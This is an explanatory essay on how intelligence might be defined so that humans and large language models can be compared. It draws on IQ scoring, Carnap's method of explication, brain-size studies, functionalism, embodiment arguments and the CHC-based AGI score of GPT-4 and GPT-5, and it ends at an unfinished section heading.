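# Defining Intelligence So That Humans and Machines Can Be Compared

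## What a definition covering both humans and machines has to do

Intelligence is an everyday word for a loose group of abilities, including reasoning, learning, planning and understanding. Psychologists have tried to define it for over a century, mostly with people in mind, and they still disagree. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, cite a 1986 survey in which two dozen experts each gave a different definition. This disagreement did fairly little harm when psychologists were only comparing people with each other. It matters more now that researchers give the same tests to large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

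One such test is a public set of 35 visual pattern puzzles from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQ scores. The website TrackingAI gives this test to LLMs, and Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) describes the procedure. Models that can process images get the original pictures, and the others get a description in words. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask the same question up to ten times and count the latest answer. In the April 2026 results in Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?*, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Pro scored 145 from the pictures and 73 from the descriptions. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus scored higher from the descriptions, with 130 compared to 82 from the pictures.

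Now suppose a woman takes the same test and scores 130. Is she more intelligent than GPT 5.4 Pro? Someone who equates intelligence with the test score has to answer no going by the model's score on the pictures and yes going by its score on the descriptions. Someone who cares about unfamiliar problems will first want to know how many similar puzzles each had seen before, which is hard to find out for an LLM when the test is public. Anyone who thinks only living things can be intelligent will ignore the scores. These people could agree on every score and still disagree about the answer, so further testing will not help them until they settle what they mean by "intelligent".

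### How an IQ score works

An IQ score is a position among human test-takers. Test makers give the test to a large sample of people, set the average result at 100 and usually set the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around the average, at 15. The rest is one line of arithmetic:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − average raw score) ÷ standard deviation of raw scores

Suppose adults solve 20 of 35 puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A person who solves 30 is 10 puzzles, or two standard deviations, above the average, so their score is 100 + 15 × 2 = 130. If results follow a normal distribution, about 98% of people score lower.

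A score of 130 is a rank relative to the other people who took the test. It does not mean 30% more intelligence than a score of 100, because the scale has no zero point from which to count. If the average in the sample were 25 puzzles instead of 20, the same 30 correct answers would earn only 115. People's raw results did rise over the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, puts the rise at 5 to 25 points per generation. Test makers therefore have to recalculate the average from time to time, and a performance that once earned 115 may later earn 100.

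The same arithmetic applies to a machine's score. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 136 in July 2026 on questions that TrackingAI keeps unpublished so that models are less likely to have been trained on them. On the usual scale, 136 is 2.4 standard deviations above the human average, higher than about 99% of people would score. The score doesn't show where GPT-5.6 Sol ranks among LLMs or how large an advance it was. Chen points out that raising an AI system's score from 50 to 55 might be a significant improvement, even though it looks minor on a scale made for people.

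One could rank machines among machines instead. Pei Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests something close to this: if a system is more intelligent than p percent of the systems compared with it, p can serve as its "IQ" as long as the comparison group stays the same. That might be useful to engineers, but a machine's number would then mean something different from a person's, so nobody could use the two numbers to compare a machine with a person.

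AI researchers more often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual score is the share of tasks a system gets right, which does not depend on how other test-takers did. A score of 60% is therefore an absolute amount, but only of success on those tasks. Drawing a conclusion about intelligence from it again requires a definition of intelligence.

### One ability or many

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and IQ tests build on this pattern. Psychologists summarise it with the general factor, or g, a statistical factor that captures what people's scores on different tests have in common. They find g by analysing the results of many people, so it primarily describes how people differ from one another.

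The psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general ability into fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve new problems, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge a person has built up by using that capacity. A puzzle with abstract shapes draws mainly on the first and a vocabulary question on the second. John Horn extended Cattell's scheme, and psychologists later merged it with John Carroll's 1993 survey of studies of mental tests to form Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. CHC theory arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid and crystallized intelligence below it, and a larger number of narrow ones, such as holding a string of digits in memory, at the bottom.

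Researchers have applied these tools to machines. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the standard clinical IQ test for adults, and tested several AI models on them. Trained clinical psychologists scored the answers against human norms. The Wechsler scale covers verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed, and the study began with the first three. It left out processing speed, which is part of a person's overall score. An AI model's speed depends heavily on the hardware, so it is unclear what a human norm for speed would mean there. Choosing subtests therefore involves a view about what is being compared.

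### Making an everyday word precise

Chen quotes the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines intelligence in terms of the ability to "understand and learn well", and objects that scientists have not settled what understanding is either. The most common definition of artificial intelligence is the ability of machines to do tasks that typically require human intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai call this definition circular because it leaves human intelligence undefined.

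The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar confusion over the word "probability". In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described a general method, which he called explication, for replacing an inexact everyday concept with a more exact one for use in science. He gave four criteria for the replacement.

- Similarity to ordinary use. The new concept should work in most of the cases where people have used the old one, though Carnap allows considerable differences.
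- Exactness. The rules for using it should be precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts, as physicists connected temperature with the motion of molecules.
- Fruitfulness. Scientists should be able to formulate many general statements with it, such as empirical laws.
- Simplicity, which comes last. It decides between concepts that do about equally well on the rest.

Carnap's own example is "fish". The everyday word once covered more or less anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals, so a sailor who called a whale a fish was using the word correctly. Zoologists found it more useful to have a narrower class that excluded sea mammals, and Carnap called this concept *Piscis* to distinguish it from the old one. *Piscis* is less similar to the everyday concept but more fruitful.

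The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* describes a more recent case. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round under its own gravity and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

On this view, nobody can discover the correct definition of intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* stresses that an explication can only be better or worse for a purpose, and that several explications of one word can coexist. The purpose here is to compare people with machines, and a definition that serves a school psychologist well may be useless for that comparison.

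Peter Strawson, another philosopher, objected that Carnap's method changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. The objection has some force here, because someone who asks whether a machine is really intelligent and gets a precisely defined score may feel that the score doesn't answer the question. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, and that they disappear or become clearer problems once the language improves. The requirement of similarity also limits how far the subject can change. It rules out Chen's example of defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but which no one would accept.

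Similarity is harder to apply to intelligence than to fish because people change how they use the word "intelligence" as machines improve. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how chess was once a stand-in for thinking and lost much of that status after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people move the boundary of "real intelligence" whenever a machine reaches it. People may have changed their view of chess because they learned that a machine can play it well without being able to do much else, or because they wanted to reserve the word "intelligence" for humans. Either way, a definition has to stay fixed while researchers compare systems. Otherwise, a system might stop counting as intelligent only because the definition changed.

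### One concept or two

Carnap also distinguished concepts by how much information they give. "Warm" sorts things into classes, "warmer than" puts them in order, and "25 degrees" gives a number. "Intelligent", "more intelligent than" and "has an IQ of 130" follow the same pattern. We can usually state more laws with numbers, but not always. Carnap noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity exactly, with a test, and then dropped it because it turned out to be unrelated to anything else. Wang adds that things can be comparable without being measurable. If one system beats another at everything, the two can be ranked, but neither can be ranked against a third that is better at some tasks and worse at others. To answer the question about the woman and GPT 5.4 Pro, we need only "more intelligent than", but even that may not give an answer for some pairs.

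Chen thinks "intelligence" should have the same sense whether someone is ranking two AI systems or two people, because people will misunderstand each other if one word names two concepts. This is a reasonable aim, but Carnap's work on probability shows that it can fail. He concluded that the rival definitions of probability were attempts to capture two different things, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. The same might be true of rival definitions of intelligence.

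Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a new goal through perceptual and cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to do so through computational algorithms. Any comparison between the two must rest on the capacity to achieve new goals, which both definitions share. One of the main disputes is whether how the goal is achieved should count as well.

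### Chen's use of the criteria

In January 2026, Chen applied Carnap's four criteria to definitions that might cover both people and AI systems, and tightened two of the criteria for that purpose.

He requires an exact definition to use words that mean the same thing for a person and for a machine. "Arithmetic calculation" meets this requirement, but "memory" does not, because one can buy more memory for a computer but not for a person.

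For fruitfulness, he requires a test that is practical to carry out and whose results carry over to the world outside it. If one test-taker beats another in the test, it should also tend to do better in similar real situations. Total electrical activity in the brain would be a poor measure because it is so difficult to test with current technology. The requirement that results carry over is probably more important for AI, since developers can train a system for a particular test.

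He then examines six definitions of intelligence: IQ test results, complex problem solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency, and the ability to predict. He favours an extended version of the last, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier used nearly the same four criteria and arrived at a different definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Carnap ranked simplicity last but gave no rule for weighing the other three against one another, so two careful people can apply his list and choose different definitions. The list is still useful because each of them has to say which criteria their definition meets less well.

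### The main views

The definitions in circulation fall into a handful of groups.

- Brain-based definitions make intelligence a property of nervous systems or of living things.
- Test-based definitions identify it with the human abilities that IQ tests and similar batteries measure. The psychologist Edwin Boring defended a blunt version: measurable intelligence is whatever the tests test.
- Problem-solving definitions make it the ability to solve problems or reach goals, whatever does the solving. They are substrate-neutral, meaning that they make no reference to the material a system is built from. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's is the best known: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", for which they also supply a formal measure.
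- Learning-efficiency definitions, such as that of the AI researcher François Chollet, look at how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had.
- Process-based views hold that the way a system arrives at an answer matters as well as the answer, so that two systems with identical results could still differ in intelligence.

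## Intelligence as a property of brains and living things

The standard examples of intelligence are people and other animals with brains, so it is natural to suspect that a brain, or at least a living body, is part of what the word means. This suspicion covers three different claims:

- Intelligence is a property of nervous systems.
- Intelligence is a form of adaptation, which helps a living thing to survive in its environment.
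- Intelligence requires a body that perceives and acts.

A healthy adult has neurons and a body and is alive, so these proposed requirements for intelligence are easy to confuse, but they don't always occur together. A plant adapts to its surroundings without having any neurons. Neurons in a laboratory dish have no body to move. A robot has a body but isn't alive. Showing that intelligence can exist without neurons therefore doesn't show that it can exist without a body.

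### Brain measures and test scores

Human intelligence depends on the brain. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how researchers can link injuries in particular parts of the brain to lower intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai report that the psychologist Arthur Jensen thought it "inescapable" that some general feature of the nervous system underlies g, such as the number of neurons or the speed at which they conduct signals.

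Brain size is the feature researchers have studied longest. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined results from 194 groups of people, more than 26,000 in all, who had had a brain scan and taken an intelligence test. In healthy people, the correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24. The square of that correlation, about 6%, is the share of the differences in IQ scores that goes with differences in brain volume. A person whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average should score about 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points above average. Knowing someone's brain volume barely improves a guess at their score, because the typical error falls only from 15 points to about 14.6.

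Earlier estimates were higher. The first study to use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) found a correlation of 0.51, and a 2005 meta-analysis found 0.33. An analysis that Gignac co-wrote put it at 0.40 for the best intelligence tests. Pietschnig and colleagues consider this inflated. They got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37 when they tried many reasonable ways of selecting and analysing the studies, although they agree that tests more closely related to g give larger correlations. The link itself seems real. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.276 in a large British sample aged 44 to 81. But size cannot be the whole explanation even among people, because, as Deary and colleagues note, men and women differ substantially in brain size and hardly at all in average intelligence.

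Researchers have therefore looked at how regions of the brain work together. Rex Jung and Richard Haier's parieto-frontal integration theory links intelligence to a network that runs mainly between the front of the brain and the parietal lobes further back. They drew on 37 imaging studies, but no region was implicated in more than 60% of them. Deary and colleagues describe a later study of 884 young adults in which the brain's connectivity at rest predicted 20% of the differences in intelligence, and they warn that such results need replicating. In *Choosing explanation over performance*, connectivity predicted general intelligence best and fluid intelligence worst.

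A study with 19 participants had suggested that more intelligent people have more efficient brain networks, in which information can pass between regions in fewer steps. Metzen, Stammen and colleagues tried to replicate this finding in *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* (2024), using four data sets with over 2,000 people in total. They found no association between g and the efficiency of the whole network in any of the data sets.

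"Neural efficiency" usually refers to the hypothesis that more intelligent people's brains use less energy on the same problem. Haier and colleagues reported this pattern in 1988 from scans of eight volunteers solving reasoning puzzles. Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink reviewed the evidence in 2009 and found it mixed, with more support from easier tasks than from hard ones.

### Why a correlate is not a definition

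Even if brain scans could predict everyone's IQ score perfectly, that would not make intelligence a property of brains. If runners with longer legs always beat runners with shorter legs, we could rank runners by measuring their legs. But "speed" still would not mean leg length, because a car has no legs and is faster than any runner.

Researchers also need an intelligence test before they can find a correlate of intelligence. If a brain scan and a good test gave different results for someone, researchers would have more reason to doubt the scan than the test.

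These studies also cannot settle whether a machine could be intelligent, because a correlation can only detect things that vary. Every person in the studies has neurons, so having neurons does not correlate with IQ, and the data cannot show whether neurons are necessary. Jensen made the related point that g cannot be found by testing a single person, whereas Hermann Ebbinghaus could study memory by testing only himself.

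### Brains across species

If intelligence were a measurable feature of brains, that feature should rank species sensibly. Absolute brain size does not, since elephants have larger brains than people. A crow's brain weighs about ten grams and a chimpanzee's nearly four hundred, yet *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) cites evidence that crows and their relatives solve problems about as well as chimpanzees.

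The usual correction is the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the brain one would expect at its body weight. Harry Jerison's formula for mammals, with weights in grams, is:

EQ = brain weight ÷ (0.12 × body weight^(2/3))

A person who weighs 65 kg has an expected brain weight of about 194 g. If their brain actually weighs 1,350 g, their encephalization quotient (EQ), the ratio of actual to expected brain weight, is about 7. Humans have the highest EQ of any living animal. Relative brain size is also a better guide than absolute size to the intelligence of crows, whose brains are large for their bodies. But capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas, even though great apes generally do better than monkeys on cognitive tests.

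Other measures also have exceptions. Desmond and Haslam point out in *What is intelligent life?* that shrews have more densely packed neurons than most mammals but are not especially clever, while African grey parrots do well with small brains. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, about three times the human number, almost all of them in the cerebellum. Counting only the neurons in the cerebral cortex would not work for an octopus, which has no cortex and has most of its neurons in its arms.

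Researchers who reject a brain measure because it ranks a gorilla below a capuchin must already be using another idea of intelligence. In practice, they mostly judge it by how well the animals solve problems.

That idea has difficulties too. Desmond and Haslam think that "intelligence" is a label for a mixture of traits that helped our own ancestors, and that people misuse it when they apply it to other species. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* criticises tests that use tasks suited to humans or take a human child as the yardstick. We should therefore be careful with claims like "a parrot is as clever as a child". But these criticisms don't make brain measures a better choice, since researchers check those measures against the same tests.

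### Neurons and parameters

Even a brain measure that worked for every animal would be hard to apply to an LLM. LLMs consist largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it is unclear what these correspond to in a brain. Pothos and Widdows put the human brain at more than 80 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. They put GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at about one trillion parameters, without giving a source. By these figures, GPT-4 has about twelve times as many parameters as a brain has neurons, but only a hundredth as many as a brain has connections. Neither comparison is very convincing, because a connection between neurons is a living structure that keeps changing, whereas a parameter is a single number that normally stays fixed after training.

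One could avoid the problem of comparing humans and machines by including neurons in the definition of intelligence. This would rule out machines before anyone tests one. In an essay for Long Now, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), describes critics who come close to this position. They think a model can only imitate intelligence, no matter what it does.

Carnap would have allowed a definition that limits intelligence to brains or living things, and it might suit a neurologist, but it would be of little use for comparing people with machines. "LLMs are not intelligent" would be true by definition, like "whales are not fish", and we would learn nothing from it about what LLMs can do. A company deciding whether to let an LLM manage its accounts would still have to ask all the same questions, using another word such as "competence".

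The definition would also conflict with how people use the word. Suppose astronomers received the first hundred prime numbers as a radio signal from a distant star. Most people would call the senders intelligent without knowing whether they had neurons.

### Whether the material matters

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument against tying the mind to one material, in a 1967 paper that he later retitled "The Nature of Mental States". He argued against the theory that a mental state such as pain or hunger is a physical state of the brain. If that theory is right, all creatures that can be hungry must share some physical state whenever they are hungry. Mammals and octopuses can both be hungry, but their nervous systems are very different, so Putnam thought it unlikely that they share one. If even one mental state common to both corresponds to a different physical state in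 each, the theory is false.

Putnam proposed identifying mental states by their function, meaning what causes them, what they cause and how they interact with other states. Different materials could then perform the same mental function, an idea philosophers call multiple realizability. This is easy to accept for simple functions, since a person, a wooden abacus and an electronic calculator can all add. If intelligence consists of functions such as learning, planning and drawing inferences, a machine could in principle be intelligent. Putnam's argument does not show whether any existing machine performs those functions.

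Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 that a state with many different physical bases might be a poor subject for science. His example was jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A geologist who tests a law only on jadeite cannot assume that it holds for nephrite. This is a serious problem for anyone who applies findings about people to other minds. Desmond and Haslam note that skilful tool use in humans is a good sign of planning and number skills because all three develop together in children. It would be a mistake to infer that a sea otter can count because it uses tools, and the same caution applies to an LLM that does well on part of an IQ test.

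William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that Putnam had described mental states loosely but brain states in fine detail. Human hunger and octopus hunger probably differ in many ways, as human and octopus brains do. If we ignore the differences in hunger, we could also ignore some of the differences between the brains, as neuroscientists do when they identify corresponding areas in different species. Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that using a different material does not always mean doing something in a different way. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one work the same way, so they don't count as an interesting case of multiple realizability.

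These replies make it less certain that very different mechanisms can produce the same kind of mind, but they give no reason to include neurons in the definition of intelligence. Just as a corkscrew works the same way in steel or aluminium, intelligence might work the same way in biological cells or silicon, provided that the mechanism is the same.

### Adaptation and survival

The psychologist Robert Sternberg considers adaptation central to intelligence. His 2011 definition, which Gignac and Szodorai quote, includes "the capacity to learn from experience", the use of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) to learn better, and "the ability to adapt to the surrounding environment". Chen reports that by 2019 Sternberg held that all intelligent behaviour contributes in some way to biological adaptation. His view is attractive partly because brains use a lot of energy and presumably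 evolved because they helped animals survive. It also explains why a hunter and an accountant can both be intelligent despite having such different skills.

Gignac and Szodorai object that adaptation is too broad a criterion for intelligence. Skin adapts to sunlight by tanning, and birds adapt to the seasons by migrating, which is partly instinct. Grasses have spread around the world, as Desmond and Haslam put it, "without planning or debating a single step".

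Sternberg could reply that skin and grass do not learn from experience. I think this answers those examples, but then learning separates intelligent adaptation from other adaptation, and it is unclear what survival adds. A mathematician who proves a theorem that nobody will ever use has done something intelligent without helping anyone survive. Adaptation also need not involve survival, since Wang's definition rests on adaptation too and can apply to software.

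### The argument that intelligence needs a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1967, and then in his book *What Computers Can't Do*, that computers would need bodies to be intelligent. He wrote that people differ from machines in having "an involved, situated, material body". A hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the food without going through a list of facts about the room to work out which ones matter, and can pick up a cup without thinking about how to move their hand. Dreyfus doubted that programmers could ever write down all this background as facts and rules.

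Pothos and Widdows defend a recent version of this view, in which the four elements of intelligence are invention, inference, self-awareness and embodiment. A body needs resources, which gives an agent reasons to act, and the body's contact with the world provides a check on the agent's beliefs. Pothos and Widdows argue that chatbots lack curiosity because they have no such needs.

If we read this as a prediction about what machines without bodies will be unable to do, it has not done very well. Pothos and Widdows themselves cite a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. They also present ChatGPT's inaccurate drawings of a chessboard as a sign that it could not see what it was doing, but acknowledge that a newer version, which also had no body, was already more accurate.

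Alternatively, a body could be required whatever the machine can do, but then it is hard to say what the requirement is. A completely paralysed person can still be intelligent, so it cannot be the ability to move. It might be a history of moving and perceiving, but then two systems with the same abilities could differ in intelligence only because of how they acquired those abilities. Pothos and Widdows also say that a general notion of intelligence should ideally allow for agents with "no embodiment at all", which is hard to reconcile with their own list.

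Chen avoids the dispute by comparing people only with AI agents, meaning systems that can also perceive and move. This removes one difference between the people and the machines, but he accepts that it leaves open whether the agents are intelligent.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Some reluctance to call machines intelligent probably comes from the separate question of whether they are conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be them. Requiring self-awareness for intelligence can blur the two questions. Pothos and Widdows argue that scientists must recognise the limits of their own understanding and distinguish themselves from their environment. Researchers could test part of this in a machine by checking whether it is right more often when it reports being confident, but a good result would not show that the machine feels anything.

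Consciousness and intelligence also do not always seem to occur together in ordinary cases. A newborn baby can presumably feel pain but can solve very few problems. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, but hardly anyone thinks it felt anything when it won.

The philosopher John Searle compared the mind with digestion, arguing that a computer simulation of a mind need not have a mind, just as a simulation of digestion does not digest food. The argument may hold for pain, since a simulation of pain might not hurt. It is weaker for problem solving, because a program that simulates a chess player makes real moves and can win.

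If consciousness lets a being do something that other systems can't, a test of ability could in principle detect the difference. Otherwise, anyone who says that only conscious beings can be fully intelligent is using "intelligent" to mean more than being able to do things.

### Gignac and Szodorai's process clause

Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence separately for people and machines, without denying that machines could be intelligent. Both definitions require the capacity to achieve new goals, but through "perceptual-cognitive" processes in people and "computational algorithms" in machines.

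They give two main reasons for including the process. Human abilities depend on attention and the senses, since nobody can repeat a string of digits without first hearing or seeing it. They also think Legg and Hutter's definition, which leaves the mechanism out, makes it harder to distinguish computation from human cognition. Their doubts about whether current AI systems were intelligent came mainly from a separate requirement that goals be new.

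The process clause does serve a purpose, because without some mention of how a goal is achieved, strength might count as intelligence. A weightlifter who lifts an unfamiliar stone has achieved a new goal, and so has a forklift truck that does the same, but the weightlifter relied mostly on muscle and the forklift mostly on hydraulics.

But this does not require a different phrase for each side. Gignac and Szodorai take an algorithm to be any set of rules or procedures that a computer uses to solve a problem, which covers nearly everything a computer might do. The two phrases may also overlap. Many cognitive scientists think human cognition is itself a kind of computation, and a child doing long division is following an algorithm. A crow fits neither definition because it is neither human nor artificial.

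In practice, the clause need not prevent a comparison. Under both definitions, a test should measure the maximal capacity to complete a new standardised task with objectively correct answers. If a woman and an LLM took such a test under the same conditions, we could compare their results without mentioning the process.

When we try to draw a conclusion, someone could object that the woman has human intelligence and the LLM has artificial intelligence, and that neither can have more than the other because these are different things. Using the same phrase for both, such as "by processing information", would prevent this objection, still rule out muscles and hydraulics, and also cover the crow. We would still have to check whether the same score means the same thing for the woman and the LLM, but we would no longer be assuming the answer in the definition.

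## Intelligence as the abilities that IQ tests measure

Researchers check brain measures against intelligence tests, so one could leave the brain out and define intelligence by the tests. Boring did this in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* in 1923, writing that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this definition narrow and meant it as a starting point, which he expected later observations to extend. He also wished that psychologists had chosen a technical term instead of an everyday word. He started with the tests because their results were stable. Adults who repeated a test got about the same score however hard they tried to improve, and a second test ranked people in roughly the same order as the first.

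### What the tests have in common

An intelligence test usually combines smaller tests of, for example, arithmetic, vocabulary and logic. Boring noted that these smaller tests correlate less with one another than whole intelligence tests do. He thought this was because each smaller test draws on both a common factor, which he called intelligence, and a special ability of its own.

For example, suppose the common factor and each small test's special ability contribute equally to the variance in people's scores on that test. Any two of these tests then correlate at 0.5. If we add up the scores on ten of them, the variance from the common factor grows 100-fold (10²), because that part is the same in every test. The variance from the special abilities grows only 10-fold, because they are unrelated and partly cancel out. The common factor now accounts for 100/110, or 91%, of the variance in the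 total, and a second battery of ten quite different tests would correlate with the first at 0.91.

John Carroll's 1993 survey, which reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results, supports the pattern, and positive correlations among mental tests are among the most reliable findings in psychology. It therefore matters fairly little which tests a psychologist gives to people, as long as there are enough of them and they are varied. This somewhat weakens the complaint that "the tests" could mean anything.

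### The definition with 52 signatories

If intelligence is defined as whatever IQ tests measure, a test can never be wrong about it. Most defenders of IQ tests hold a less extreme view. In *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, Gottfredson (1994) described intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly, and wrote that it is more than "test-taking smarts". She made a separate claim that IQ tests measure this capability well, so a test could in principle miss someone's intelligence. A machine might also have the abilities she listed, but the evidence that the tests measure them well comes entirely from people.

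Fifty-two professors signed the statement, which appeared in the Wall Street Journal. Gottfredson had invited 131, of whom 100 replied in time. Of the 48 who declined, 7 said the statement did not represent the mainstream and 11 did not know whether it did. Only 4 said they declined because they disputed the concept of general intelligence. This is decent evidence of support among specialists, although Gottfredson chose the invitees herself and did not let them revise the text. She wrote it during the controversy over the book *The Bell Curve*. The statement also suggests that genes might partly explain differences in average IQ between racial groups. Mainstream scientists now reject that claim, but the definition of intelligence does not depend on it.

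### What the scores predict

Defining intelligence by tests is of interest partly because the scores predict more than other test scores. Gottfredson's statement describes the relation with IQ as very strong for education and military training, moderate for social competence and modest for obeying the law. In 2015, Bettina Roth and colleagues combined studies of more than 100,000 pupils and found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and school grades, after statistical corrections. Squaring this correlation shows that about 29% of the variation in grades is associated with variation in test scores.

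Psychologists disagree about how strongly intelligence test scores correlate with job performance. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who both signed Gottfredson's statement, put the correlation at 0.51 in 1998. Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed the evidence in 2022 and got 0.31. In 2024, using only studies from this century, they got 0.22. These correlations correspond to 26%, 10% and 5% of the variance in job performance.

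Much of the dispute is about how to allow for people whom the studies never observe. A firm that hires only high scorers has employees with similar scores, which hides some of the test's predictive value. Researchers correct for this with a standard formula. If scores among employees are only two-thirds as spread out as among applicants, the formula raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.36. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had applied large corrections to studies of existing employees, most of whom had not been hired using the test. Critics replied that employers also select people by education and experience, which are related to IQ, so leaving out the correction makes the estimate too low.

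Even if the lowest estimate is correct, the tests could help an employer who hires hundreds of people, but they would predict little about any one of them. Boring had already pointed out that the US army had competent surgeons with low scores. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* also limits the claim about prediction to people in high-income countries.

All of these correlations describe people. A woman who does well on abstract puzzles will almost certainly remember tomorrow some of what a colleague tells her today, so nobody needs to test for that separately. An LLM that does well on the same puzzles may not remember any of it, so researchers have to test its memory as well.

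### A human test battery for AI

AI researchers have their own debate about general intelligence, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that they have mostly ignored the psychologists' definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop CHC theory, co-wrote the paper.

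Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from that theory and weight each at 10%, for a maximum AGI Score of 100%. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), McGrew had earlier listed 16 broad abilities, and the AGI definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors.

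Hendrycks and colleagues give all ten domains equal weight. In people, skill at unfamiliar reasoning problems might deserve extra weight because it strongly predicts performance on other mental tasks, but they doubt that this holds for AI systems. Boring added up test scores to isolate a common factor, whereas the AGI Score is only a sum, which one could calculate even if the ten abilities had nothing in common.

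Each domain consists of smaller abilities worth between 1 and 6 points, and most of them have pass marks:

- For science, worth 2 points, a system needs the top mark in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) on the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school pupils take. It gains nothing by passing the third.
- For induction, worth 4 points, it solves pattern puzzles known as Raven's matrices, once from pictures and once from descriptions. Each version earns nothing below the human average, 1 point from the average up to the 90th percentile, and 2 points from there.
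- For visual reasoning, worth 2 points, it has to exceed 80% on each of five benchmarks. A system that got 79% on all five would earn nothing.
- For avoiding made-up facts, worth 4 points, it has to give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in a factual quiz.

The results for two OpenAI models, in points out of 10 per domain, were as follows.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
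|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number after two days | 0 | 0 |
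| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil for one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's score of 57% is not the percentage of questions it answered correctly, because points depend on pass marks. A typical person would score below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a perfect score represents someone highly proficient in everything tested, and the maths domain alone includes multivariable calculus. On induction, someone exactly at the human average would earn 2 points out of 4, the same as GPT-5.

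The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking result. To test this ability, an evaluator might tell the system a limerick or a short story, give it about two days' worth of other experiences, and then ask about what it was told in a new session without internet search. Neither model could retain the information. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would still be severely limited. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the same framework but argues against taking a simple average of the scores. The result of a memory test also depends heavily on what counts as outside help.

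*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its domains in advance, so that developers can't claim success based on whichever abilities their systems happen to have. It also finds that the definition does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

### Scores since GPT-5

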